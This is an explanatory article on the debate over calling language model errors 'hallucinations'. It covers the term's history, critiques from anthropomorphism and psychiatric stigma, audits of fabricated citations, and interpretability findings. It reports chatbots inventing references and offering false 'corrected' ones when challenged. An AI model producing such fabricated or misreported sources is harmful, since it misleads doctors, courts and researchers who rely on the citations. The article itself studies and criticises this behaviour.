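# Objections to calling language model errors "hallucinations": anthropomorphism and psychiatric stigma

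## How false machine output came to be called hallucination

In writing about artificial intelligence, a hallucination is fluent machine output that is false or that the source material given to the machine does not support. The word became common with chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models. These programs are trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and they produce answers by repeating that prediction. Researchers have never agreed on an exact definition of hallucination. Critics object that the word implies a mind capable of perceiving and that it makes careless use of a symptom of psychiatric illness.

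Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot for a study on whether night shifts raise the risk of kidney stones. The chatbot returns a complete reference, with three authors, a plausible title, a real journal, a page range and a DOI, the permanent code that publishers assign to an article. The doctor looks up the DOI and finds nothing, because the article doesn't exist. Courts also receive filings that cite nonexistent cases. The data analyst Damien Charlotin started a database of AI hallucinations in legal decisions in April 2025, and a year later it listed more than 1,300 instances.

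A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the tokens that came next in the training documents become more probable. References in those documents constantly repeat the same rigid form, so the model reproduces that form very well. If an article is famous, the training text contains its reference many times, and after the first surname nearly all the probability falls on the correct continuation. For an article on night shifts and kidney stones, there may be no such reference. The probability then spreads over many surnames and title words that would fit, the software still picks one, and each pick affects the next. This basic procedure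 doesn't check whether the article exists, so true and invented references come from the same calculation and look alike. Many chatbots now search the web before answering, and developers train them to decline some questions. This makes invented references rarer, but the sentences still come from token prediction.

### The clinical meaning

Medicine used the word "hallucination" long before computing did. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, take their clinical definition from Blom, who describes a hallucination as "a percept, experienced by a waking individual", without an "appropriate stimulus from the extracorporeal world", the world outside the body. The word "waking" excludes dreams, and "percept" excludes thoughts, so someone who only imagines a voice is not hallucinating. Wilkinson, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking about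 hallucinations*, similarly give the usual meaning as a perceptual experience that lacks a sensory stimulus. They add that hallucinations are prominent in several psychiatric conditions and also occur in a minority of healthy people. Medicines and psychedelic drugs can also cause them.

Clinicians distinguish hallucination from illusion, delusion and confabulation. An illusion is a misperception of a real stimulus, as when someone takes a coat on a hook for a man. A delusion is a false belief held firmly against the evidence, and it need not involve seeing or hearing anything. In confabulation, a patient fills a gap in memory with an event that never happened, believes it, and does not intend to deceive. Hallucination is not obviously the closest of these terms to the doctor's invented reference, and critics have proposed confabulation, among other names, as a replacement.

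Researchers still disagree about how hallucinations arise. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss one account, predictive processing, in which the brain continually generates a model of the world and corrects it when the senses signal an error. In this account, hallucinations can occur when the brain gives its own predictions too much or too little weight. In 1982, a Cambridge doctoral student complained of a somewhat similar fault in a computer program.

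### Two early senses in computing

That complaint is an early use of the word with a clear meaning close to today's, though probably not the first in the field. Computer scientists have written "hallucinate" since at least 1971, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *‘Hallucinate’ Is Dictionary.com’s Word of the Year for 2023* (2023).

The student, John Irving Tait, presented a program called Scrabble in *Automatic summarising of English texts*. It condensed short English texts using stored predictions about what a text on a given topic was likely to contain. An earlier program, FRUMP, also relied on expectations, and Tait had noticed that it could match them to a text that meant something else. The media scholar Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, quotes the passage in which Tait calls this fault "the hallucination of matches". Tait explained that FRUMP had managed "to see in the incoming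 text a text which fits its expectations". It bothered Tait most that the program gave no sign of the failure. Tait thought that a system that completely misreads a text without any sign of difficulty should not be called robust, and that it would do better to produce no analysis at all. Scrabble therefore included unexpected material in its summaries, since Tait thought this was likely to be the part of a text that mattered. The same concern about unsignalled failure applies to invented references, which would do little harm if they looked doubtful.

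In image processing, "hallucination" was at first the name of a goal. Mjolsness (1986), in *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, wanted a network that could clean up fingerprint images before a computer compared them. (Some sources date the thesis to 1985, when it was submitted, but the title page is dated 1986.) Investigators match prints by their minutiae, the points where ridges branch or end, and sweat pores and smudges create false minutiae in a raw image. In the first stage, called "hallucination", the network would learn to produce clean, fingerprint-like patterns from random input. This was meant to give it the right "vocabulary" of outputs before they were tied to the input. Mjolsness would then modify the network so that a real, noisy print led to a clean pattern close to that print.

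The second stage was harder. Mjolsness got an acceptable match between input and output for one-dimensional slices of fingerprint images, but reported that a satisfactory two-dimensional network had not materialised. This loosely resembles the invented reference, where the model has the vocabulary of citations but no link to an actual article. Mjolsness was also wary of borrowed terms, at least for neurons, and described any resemblance between the thesis's "neural" equations and real neurons as "a historical coincidence".

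The best-known use of the term in its positive sense came from Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University. Faces in surveillance footage are often tiny, and *Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000) described an algorithm that enlarged them by learning what faces look like. An earlier version appeared as a technical report in September 1999. For each point in a blurred face, the algorithm searched a collection of sharp photographs for the face that best matched at that point and took its fine detail. It then solved for a sharp image that fitted both this detail and the blurred original. It could turn an image of 12 by 16 pixels into one of 96 by 128. Baker and Kanade wrote that the extra pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated", and called the method "our hallucination algorithm".

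Baker and Kanade tested their algorithm on 100 images from a set of 596 photographs of 278 people. Given enough training images, it almost always beat a standard method of interpolation. But it did worse on a mixed set made up mostly of outdoor scenes, presumably because it was adding the detail of faces to things that were not faces. Baker and Kanade acknowledged that the enlargement adds no new information. Yet they expected that people asked whether they had seen a person before would be "much more confident" with the enlarged image, and they listed this as a benefit. With an invented reference, the same effect is the danger, because the detail raises the reader's confidence without providing any evidence.

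Ji and colleagues credit Baker and Kanade with the first use of the word in computer vision, but Mjolsness used it more than a decade earlier. Ji and colleagues correctly note that researchers in that field take advantage of hallucination rather than avoid it, for instance to fill in missing parts of a picture. The negative sense has since reached computer vision too, and researchers now also speak of hallucination when a captioning program mentions an object that is not in the photograph.

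### From translation software to the dictionary

By 2015 programs could generate text that looked like a real document, and the word "hallucinate" began to be applied to such text. Andrej Karpathy, later a founding member of OpenAI, wrote a blog post called *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) about small networks that predicted text one character at a time. One of them, trained on 96 megabytes of Wikipedia, produced an encyclopedia-like passage containing a Yahoo web address. Karpathy remarked that the address didn't exist and "the model just hallucinated it". This was an early case of much the same error as the doctor's dead DOI. Karpathy also used the word for entire pages of fake algebraic geometry, where no single item was the mistake, which is nearer to Baker and Kanade's meaning. He sounds delighted throughout the post.

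Translation researchers used "hallucination" to describe failures. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018, though some accounts date it to 2017), Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues applied the word to "highly pathological" translations that had no connection to the source text. They showed how to provoke such translations, found that many common model designs produced them, and made them less frequent by adding altered examples to the training data.

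The usage spread to other tasks. In 2022 Ji and colleagues reviewed work on summarisation, dialogue and question answering as well as translation. Their most inclusive definition of hallucination was content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". In one of their examples, an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, but the machine's summary gives 2021. In another, the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which is not in the article. This also counts as a hallucination, although such an addition may be true. A chatbot answering a question without a source document has no text to be faithful to, so when people applied the word to chatbots, they judged the output against facts about the world instead. Ji and colleagues had already seen this change in research on question answering.

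By then, companies were using the word in their own warnings. In 2021, Meta cautioned that its chatbot BlenderBot 2 was prone to hallucinations, which it explained as "confident statements that are not true". In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, with a notice that such models tend to "hallucinate text". Galactica produced a citation to a nonexistent paper under the name of a real researcher in the field, and Meta withdrew the model after two days. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, and the press began using the word for the chatbot's mistakes.

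Two dictionaries made "hallucinate" their word of the year for 2023. The Cambridge Dictionary had until then defined it as "to seem to see, hear, feel or smell something" that is not there, usually because of illness or drugs (The Bookseller, *Hallucinate crowned Cambridge Dictionary's 2023 Word of the Year*, 2023). It then added a second definition for artificial intelligence that produces false information. In the University of Cambridge's announcement (2023), Henry Shevlin said he expected psychological vocabulary to stretch further as people tried to describe the new systems. Dictionary.com, which chose the same word, had added its own AI definition only that year. Smithsonian Magazine compared the change to the way "spam" and "virus" gained new meanings, a process linguists call metaphorical extension. It also traced the word to a Latin verb meaning to dream or to wander mentally, which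 is much vaguer than the clinical sense.

### Why this word

Some critics have suspected that the term was chosen because it helps sell the product by making a defect sound like a quirk of a powerful mind. The writer Naomi Klein argued that the "architects and boosters" of generative AI had settled on "hallucinate" and that the word fed the industry's favourite myth about itself. The language columnist Ben Zimmer traced the usage to Karpathy's post and the translation paper, which seemed to place its origin at OpenAI and Google.

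Pearson shared the suspicion that the word was chosen as marketing, but found it a little too satisfying and checked it against the early papers, which do not support it. Tait, Mjolsness, and Baker and Kanade all used the word long before there were chatbots to sell, and for unrelated purposes. Tait was also harsher about silent errors than many later commentators. Even the two texts that Zimmer picked out are weak evidence of a marketing plan. Karpathy's post appeared in May 2015, some months before OpenAI existed. The translation paper does mention the risk of losing users' trust, and Pearson notices that this comes before the harm to a user who believes a wrong translation, but the paper also uses the phrase "highly pathological", which would be odd in an advertisement. Pearson's finding about the word's origin does not explain why companies were content to keep it, and Pearson thinks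 it has been very useful to people promoting AI.

Pearson also wants to revive the older image-processing sense for public use. In that sense, all of a generative model's output is hallucination, and some of it happens to be accurate. This fits the account of token prediction better than applying the word only to errors.

Ji and colleagues give the researchers' own reason for the term. A hallucination feels real and is hard to tell apart from genuine perception. Unfaithful text is likewise fluent and natural, seems to rest on the context provided, and is hard to spot at first glance. The likeness is in how the output appears, and it doesn't require the machine to experience anything. Unlike a hallucinated voice, which may fool the person who hears it, the invented reference may fool the doctor who reads it.

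## The objection that the word implies a perceiving mind

The most common objection to "hallucination" is that it implies software has a mind. Critics who raise it usually make at least one of three claims, which need different evidence. The first is that hallucinating means perceiving something that isn't there, and a language model does not perceive. The second is that people who hallucinate mostly perceive the world correctly, so the word suggests that a chatbot normally reports the truth and occasionally makes mistakes, although the same process produces its true and false sentences. The third is that the word makes a product defect sound like a quirk of the machine and draws attention away from the company that sells it.

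### Emily Bender's case

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has objected that "hallucination" suggests a model that perceives and has experiences. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites Bender's post of 16 November 2022, the day after Meta released Galactica, for this objection. Bender repeated it to Ben Zimmer for a Wall Street Journal column in April 2023, and Zimmer (2024) quotes the remarks in *Slang Sense of "Catfishing"*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Bender said that the word "suggests that the language model is having perceptions and experiences", and also worried about "making light of what can be a serious mental health symptom". This second worry is about patients and would apply even if machines could perceive.

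Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna gave the same two reasons in their book *The AI Con* (2025), in a passage that elena@aseachange.com quoted in the forum post *File under*. They added a condition to the psychiatric reason, saying that the word makes light of serious illness "if it's used tongue-in-cheek". Their other reason is that language models have no perceptions, and that suggesting otherwise is "yet more unhelpful anthropomorphization", the attribution of human traits to something that isn't human. They avoid saying that these systems "think" for the same reason.

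By January 2026 the argument had come to centre on the developers of the systems. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), Bender and Nanna Inie, a researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, list "hallucinating" and "reasoning capabilities" as wording that vendors use to make their products seem human. They argue that such language portrays developers as unaccountable for inaccurate or even deadly output. The essay does not object that the word makes light of illness, but it does warn that people prone to delusions are at particular risk when they treat chatbots as human. Bender and Inie also deny that a chatbot can "make up" facts or make "mistakes", so replacing "hallucination" with "mistake" would not satisfy them.

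These critics trace their complaint to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 criticised researchers for naming the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He wrote that such a researcher was "merely begging the question" and might mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics", a phrase that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later took up, according to *Wishful mnemonics* (2023). A longer extract in *Danger of suggestive terminology* shows that he did not object to descriptive names in ordinary programming, where he found it "liberating and enlightening" to refer to parts of a program by their purposes, but to names for abilities that nobody has shown the program to have.

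"Hallucination" is an odd example of a wishful mnemonic because it names a failure. But Bender and Inie argue that saying a system "ignored" something implies that it could have paid attention. By the same reasoning, saying a chatbot "hallucinates" implies that it could have seen correctly. Under McDermott's test, researchers could call the doctor's invented kidney-stone reference a case of G0034 and still establish that the DOI leads nowhere and count how often this happens. They would lose only the hint about the cause, which the critics distrust.

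### Does a language model perceive anything?

The biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu set out the perception argument in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* (2023). They write that a hallucination can lead a person to false beliefs, as when someone hears voices and concludes that a government agency is sending messages. They argue that a language model has no sense impressions and no "beliefs in the conventional sense" that such impressions could distort.

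In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan argues that a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can revise them in light of evidence, which a bare language model cannot do. Given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a model will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". Given a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned after the ring was destroyed, it will continue with "the Shire". The model produces both answers in the same way, although the first is true of the world and the second is true only of a novel. Shanahan adds that knowing which word tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. A larger system that consults outside sources and corrects itself comes closer to having beliefs, which matters more now that many chatbots search the web. Shanahan does not rule out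 that some future system could deserve the word "belief".

Shanahan does not want to ban mental vocabulary. People say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, and this does no harm because nobody goes on to reason with the phone. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it were a rational agent. Shanahan worries that chatbots behave so much like people that users forget they are speaking in shorthand. In a footnote to the later *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan mentions that the shorthand can be kept safe by describing the model as playing a role. Both papers are mainly about words such as "know" and "believe", but a short extension of their reasoning suggests that "hallucinate" would be harmless if everyone understood it as a figure of speech.

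The claim that these systems have no perceptions also needs qualifying, because some of them take in sound or pictures. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper turns recordings into text, and it sometimes transcribes words that nobody spoke. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026), published in a psychiatry journal, compares such errors with the voices that some patients hear. Whisper is more likely to insert words when a recording is silent or the speaker articulates poorly. Similarly, people who hear voices are more likely to perceive words in ambiguous sounds, and hearing loss raises the risk of auditory hallucinations. Whisper's insertions often repeat themselves, as the voices do. De Boer and colleagues also report that 38% of the insertions contain explicit harm, such as violence, and that the voices are often abusive. This last parallel is weaker, since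 by their own account Whisper's violent phrases come from patterns in its training data and have nothing to do with fear.

They conclude that the analogy is "functional rather than experiential". Whisper calculates which words are likely given the sound. It "does not 'hear' voices". For chatbots that only process text, they reject even the functional analogy and prefer "confabulation".

The comparison is looser with pictures. Shanahan points out that an image-reading model might report a dog when a photograph contains a kennel, because the two tend to appear together. A clinician would probably call this an illusion, because the model misread a real object. A model that transcribes words from silence comes closer to the clinical definition of a hallucination. The reference that the chatbot invented for the doctor resembles neither case, because the chatbot's input was a typed question and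 the fault was not in how it processed that question.

If "perceive" means turning a signal from a microphone or camera into a description, some AI systems do it and can do it wrongly. If it means having an experience, as the clinical definition requires, the comparison with Whisper gives no reason to think that any of them do. More generally, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that a system's performance may justify describing it "as if" it had goals or a memory, but that claiming it understands or is conscious requires separate support.

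Even where the perception argument is sound, it shows only that the word is not literally true of chatbots. Ji and colleagues did not claim that it was. They used it because the output looks convincing. Few people are misled by the term "computer virus", although a computer virus isn't an organism. The word "hallucination" does harm only if people draw false conclusions from it, which even experts may do. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terminology was common and growing. They describe anthropomorphism as an automatic response that technical training does not remove, and argue that the assumptions behind such terms, though often useful, may narrow the research people do.

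### Is false output an exception?

Bergstrom and Ogbunu's second objection does not depend on perception. In medicine, hallucinations and confabulations both result from an apparent malfunction of the senses or of cognition. But a chatbot that gives the population of Mars as 2.5 billion is "behaving exactly as it was designed to". Its designers built it to guess when its training data run out. Shanahan's example of Armstrong and Frodo supports this objection, which is strong for a model that has only learned to predict text.

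Commercial chatbots go through further training, however, and in at least one of them false answers can have a separate cause. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model several generations behind the company's current ones. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), gives the full account. The researchers looked for "features", patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how they influence one another. They found a circuit that is active by default and leads the model to reply that it doesn't have enough information. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates a "known entities" feature, which suppresses this circuit, so the model answers. A question about "Michael Batkin", a name unknown to the model,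 leaves the circuit active, and the model declines to answer.

The researchers then artificially activated the "known answer" features, and the model replied fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess. A similar error can happen without intervention when a name is familiar enough to activate these features but the model has no other information about the person. The default circuit then switches off when it shouldn't, and the model invents a plausible answer. The surname of a well-published kidney specialist could conceivably have the same effect on the doctor's chatbot, but the experiments did not cover invented references.

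This finding counts against the claim that true and false output always arise in the same way. Token prediction produces both the answer about Jordan and the invention about Batkin, but the invention also requires a safeguard to fail, and it is reasonable to call that failure a malfunction. Bergstrom and Ogbunu wrote in April 2023 about chatbots that guessed by design, whereas Anthropic had trained this model to decline to guess. Their argument still applies to the model's underlying token prediction, and Anthropic agrees that training a model to predict tokens encourages invention.

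This evidence is limited, because the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and the tools themselves may create some of what the researchers see. Also, not all false answers have this cause. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) separates answers that are wrong and arbitrary from several other kinds, and calls it unhelpful to group such different mechanisms under the single heading of hallucination. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model may name the correct variant of a protein on one attempt and a wrong variant on the next. A model that has learned a popular misconception will instead be wrong every time. Nothing has malfunctioned in that case, because the model repeats the misconception just as it would repeat a fact, so the critics' argument holds in full.

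Claude's misfiring circuit is also poor evidence of a mind. The feature responds to whether a name is familiar, not whether an answer is true. The researchers chose the label "known entities", so McDermott's warning applies to it, but they also provided the kind of evidence McDermott wanted by switching the feature on and observing what the model then did. This supports a claim about the feature's function, but it doesn't show that the model believed anything about Batkin or had any experience, and nothing in the process involves the senses. The failure is more like confabulation. De Boer and colleagues describe a theory in which the human mind has a kind of "editor" that checks what memory retrieves, and people confabulate when the check fails. Anthropic also says that the model "proceeds to confabulate".

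### Does the word protect the makers?

Mary Shaw, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objected on different grounds in a 2024 paper with Eunsuk Kang. Shaw called the fashion for the word "appalling", partly because it "spins actual errors as somehow being idiosyncratic quirks of the system". *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) rightly treats this as separate from the complaint about perception. Someone who thought chatbots could perceive might still want companies to describe wrong answers as errors.

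Shaw insists that false outputs are errors, while Bergstrom and Ogbunu deny that they are malfunctions. Both can be right, because a product can be defective by design. A ladder built exactly to plan may still be too weak to stand on, and its designer is then at fault. Bergstrom and Ogbunu similarly hold chatbots' creators responsible for designing them to impress people without taking enough care over truth.

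Bender and Inie attribute part of the problem to grammar. Sentences such as "the model creates realistic video" make the system the agent and leave out the people who built it and use it. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* makes the same point about the verb "decided", arguing that responsibility looks less clear if a system decided something than if a company "configured, tested, and deployed" a model with known limitations. "The chatbot hallucinated" leaves out the company, but so does "the chatbot made an error", although Shaw's plainer word removes the suggestion of a charming quirk.

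At least one company has tried to shift responsibility to its chatbot. Air Canada's support chatbot wrongly told a customer that they could claim a bereavement discount after booking. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay damages. Air Canada attempted the evasion that the critics fear, but its argument didn't depend on the word "hallucination".

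### Evidence that wording changes belief

All three arguments assume that descriptions of AI affect what people think of it. Before writing their essay, Inie and Bender tested a version of this assumption with two colleagues in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga et al., 2024). They invented eight pairs of products, including a language tutor and a system for driverless lorries, and wrote two short descriptions of each product, one in human-like terms and one without them. For each pair, the 954 participants saw one product described in each way and chose between them. Some chose the product they would trust for themselves, others chose the one likely to give users better output, and one group made both choices.

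Overall, the human-like wording made no significant difference. Participants chose the product with the human-like description about 51% of the time, both for personal trust and for output. The researchers also divided the wording into four categories, and "hallucinate" would belong with the words that present a machine as a "cognizer", something that perceives or thinks. In the first of two rounds, participants chose the products with cognizer wording in 56.5% of the choices about personal trust, but the effect disappeared in the second round, when the researchers moved that wording to different products. The original products, which were recommendation systems and personal assistants, still did somewhat better with another kind of human-like description, so the first result may have had more to do with the products than with the words. For a pair of security and monitoring drones, participants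 in the first round preferred the plainer descriptions.

The design has weaknesses, since the products were imaginary and participants had to choose one even if they distrusted both. Many said they had picked the lesser of two evils. Still, the result went against a concern Bender has raised for years, and she and the other researchers reported it plainly.

Hou and colleagues used longer texts and asked directly about responsibility. They edited published articles about language models or recommendation systems into versions that described the systems in human-like or plainer terms. Participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages, and 815 passed the comprehension test. In one task they read about a harm involving AI and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility. The researchers used Bayes factors, which can provide evidence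 for the absence of an effect as well as for its presence. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For the articles on language models alone, the evidence was against an effect on how people ranked the developer but inconclusive on how they ranked the AI system.

Another group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Their opinion of AI's effect on society fell sharply, so a single session can change some views. But those articles didn't change how they ranked users or developers either. The ranking may be hard to change, in which case the lack of an effect from human-like wording is weaker evidence about responsibility than it first appears. Hou and colleagues also allow that small effects could build up over years of exposure, which a single session can't test.

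Both experiments changed whole descriptions, and no published experiment appears to have varied only the word "hallucination". *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) comes close. It found that people were less willing to trust a chatbot's next answer after a hallucination than after a factual error, but it compared different kinds of error, so it cannot isolate the effect of the name. A single label may still matter. Bender and Inie cite research in which people associated "artificial intelligence" with greater competence than terms such as "decision support systems". Researchers could test the word directly by showing all participants the doctor's invented reference, calling it a hallucination for half of them and an error for the rest, and asking who should be held responsible.

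## The objections from psychiatry: inaccuracy, leniency and stigma

Psychiatrists objected to the word "hallucination" in print in 2023, soon after ChatGPT made the computing sense familiar. Like Bender, they pointed out that a chatbot perceives nothing. They also argued that the word is too mild for a faulty tool's errors and may harm people who hallucinate.

### Emsley's five references

Emsley, the editor of the journal *Schizophrenia*, had much the same experience as the doctor with the kidney-stone reference. In *ChatGPT*, Emsley (2023) describes asking the chatbot for advice on methods while planning a study of the brain changes that accompany antipsychotic treatment, using existing MRI scans. Most of the advice was sensible, if mundane. When Emsley asked which brain regions would be of particular interest, the chatbot's suggestions included the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain.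 Emsley had not expected this and asked for supporting literature.

ChatGPT supplied five references, some attributed to established researchers and reputable journals. The first was a real and well-known study, but it did not focus on the thalamus. Emsley searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and Google Scholar by author, title and journal, but could not find three of the other four. The DOIs led to unrelated articles. When Emsley told ChatGPT to check one of the incorrect references, it apologised and gave a "correct" one. That reference was also wrong, as was its third attempt.

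Emsley also asked about familiar papers, including Emsley's own, and some of the answers were plainly wrong. A reader can detect an invented reference by searching an index, but a misreported finding is harder to catch because the reader has to know the paper or open it.

In the editorial, Emsley complains that people have "charitably" called such output hallucinations. He considers this a misnomer, because "Hallucinations are false perceptions", and prefers two research misconduct terms from the US Office of Research Integrity. As Emsley gives the definitions, fabrication is making up data or results, and falsification is manipulating, changing or omitting them so that the research "is not accurately represented". The untraceable references would then be fabrications, and the wrong accounts of real papers would be falsifications. The definitions fit only loosely, since a reference is neither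 data nor a result, but they distinguish errors that need different checks.

### Invented references since 2023

Emsley cited three early studies of ChatGPT's references. In one, of 115 references in medical text, 47% were fabricated, 46% were real but inaccurate and only 7% were entirely right. In another, only two of 35 references were real, and 21 were plausible mixtures of several actual papers. These figures are for chatbots from 2023.

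Newer models still invent references when they work from memory. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched nothing in four bibliographic indexes. Overall, 55.4% of responses were fabricated, compared with 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer about half the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. Ordinary users may see different rates, because the researchers included some very small models and required complete bibliographic details.

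Web search greatly reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten systems had cited. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses didn't work and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. All ten systems are now at least a generation old.

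Some invented references reach print. Topaz also led an audit, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, of about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers. The share of papers citing a nonexistent article rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The audit found 4,046 such references in 2,810 papers, and publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of those papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports 146,932 for 2025 alone. The totals are not comparable, because Yin's audit included preprints from several fields, whereas Topaz's team left out every reference without a PubMed identifier.

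Topaz's team could not tell what had caused the fabrications in the published papers. According to Practical Neurology, the causes they considered possible were careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct, and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research. Emsley's word is more practical here because an auditor can call a reference fabricated without knowing whether a person or a program invented it, whereas "hallucinated" presupposes a program.

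The test of 26 models also supports Emsley's point that there is more than one kind of false reference. Even when a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, it listed the authors correctly only about half the time. In the incorrect lists, the first author was usually right and the model had invented the others. Topaz and colleagues remark that people often group all these errors as hallucinations. They did not check whether the real papers supported the passages, so their results don't show how often models misreport what a paper found, which was Emsley's other worry.

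### Is "hallucination" too lenient?

The word "charitably" matters because nobody blames a person for hallucinating, whereas a researcher who fabricates results can lose their career. Emsley calls ChatGPT a "profoundly defective tool" and asks how its use in research could be permitted without a public outcry.

But the terms from the misconduct rules imply a motive. A researcher who fabricates data normally knows that the data are false, and there is little reason to think that ChatGPT knew this about the thalamus references. Emsley acknowledges this and allows that "confabulations" would be a better description if one assumes no malicious intent. However, a confabulating patient is as blameless as a hallucinating one, so this concession gives up most of the severity that Emsley wanted. The complaint about leniency is stronger when directed at the company, because "defective" describes products,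 and a manufacturer can be at fault for a defective product that has no intentions. Mary Shaw's insistence on "errors" also allows the company to be held responsible, without the vocabulary of misconduct.

Emsley's own language has problems that other critics find in "hallucination". Emsley had ChatGPT draft an editorial about using ChatGPT in research, and it kept leaving out citations or references. Emsley attributed a mood to the software, seeing "a decided reluctance to perform the task", perhaps because of their earlier exchange about false references. Near the end, Emsley compares ChatGPT to a colleague with pseudologia fantastica, a psychiatric term for elaborate, habitual lying, and would not recommend collaborating with either. The editorial makes no argument about stigma, and this comparison uses a psychiatric condition to represent unreliability, which is what other psychiatrists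 feared "hallucination" would do.

### Østergaard and Nielbo on imprecision

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, and Kristoffer Nielbo, who directs the university's Center for Humanities Computing, raised the question of stigma three months before Emsley's editorial. Their paper, *False Responses From Artificial Intelligence Models Are Not Hallucinations* (2023), responded to a *New England Journal of Medicine* article about medical uses of GPT-4. That article had mentioned that a false response is sometimes called a hallucination. Østergaard and Nielbo object that the term is imprecise and potentially stigmatising, according to the center's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*.

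They thought it unconstructive to criticise a term without offering another, and "given the topic and the timing" they asked AI for advice, starting with GPT-3.5. They suggest more specific labels, such as "non sequitur" for a conclusion that doesn't follow and "hasty generalization" for one drawn from too little evidence. They argue that a label that describes the fault may help engineers find its cause.

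The usage these critics object to is imprecise. They report that AI researchers use "hallucination" for a response that the training data do not justify. By that definition, a chatbot that repeats a popular misconception is not hallucinating, even though its answer is false, because the misconception is common in its training data.

Clinical hallucinations also vary more than the computing literature suggests. Ji and colleagues justified the term on the grounds that a hallucination feels real and is hard to tell apart from real perception. Dolcini, in *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences*, points out that this is how philosophers define hallucination for the sake of argument. Actual hallucinations are often fragmentary or inconsistent, or seem less real than ordinary perception. In many cases the person knows that what they see or hear isn't there, which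 clinicians call insight. ChatGPT's reference to a nonexistent thalamus study was complete, consistent and given without warning, so it resembles the philosophers' hallucination more than it does many that patients report.

### The exchange in *JAMA Internal Medicine*

In August 2023, *JAMA Internal Medicine* published a letter by Rami Hatem, Brianna Simmons and Joseph Thornton, of the psychiatry department at the University of Florida. They were responding to an article on chatbots in medical practice in which Teva Brender, an internist in San Francisco, had used the word "hallucination". They recommended "confabulation" as closer to clinical usage, and gave citing nonexistent references as an example. They also said that "confabulation" "avoids further stigmatization of both AI and persons who experience hallucinations". AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really 'hallucinate'?* quotes both the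 letter and Brender's reply.

Brender agreed that "hallucination" is stigmatising and "should be abandoned", but had doubts about the replacement because its medical definition rules out an intention to deceive. Brender argued that mentioning intention, even to deny it, suggests that the model could have intentions, and so raises "the troublesome question of sentience".

The three Florida psychiatrists accepted this. In *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, an editorial published in *Cureus* three weeks later, Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023) replace "confabulation" with "AI misinformation". They too consulted ChatGPT, which gave "misinformation" as an accurate word.

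The editorial still calls "hallucination" "stigmatizing to both AI systems and individuals who experience hallucinations". The claim about AI systems is hard to defend. People suffer from stigma when others avoid them, refuse them work or stop believing them. Nothing in the editorial suggests that a chatbot can suffer in this way, and its next sentence recommends "AI misinformation" partly because the term does not attribute "lifelike characteristics" to AI. The claim may mean only that the word gives AI an undeservedly bad name. But the editorial also warns that clinicians who don't know about these errors may harm patients, and it says doctors should verify what a chatbot produces, so it recommends some distrust of chatbots itself. The claim about people who experience hallucinations doesn't depend on the one about AI.

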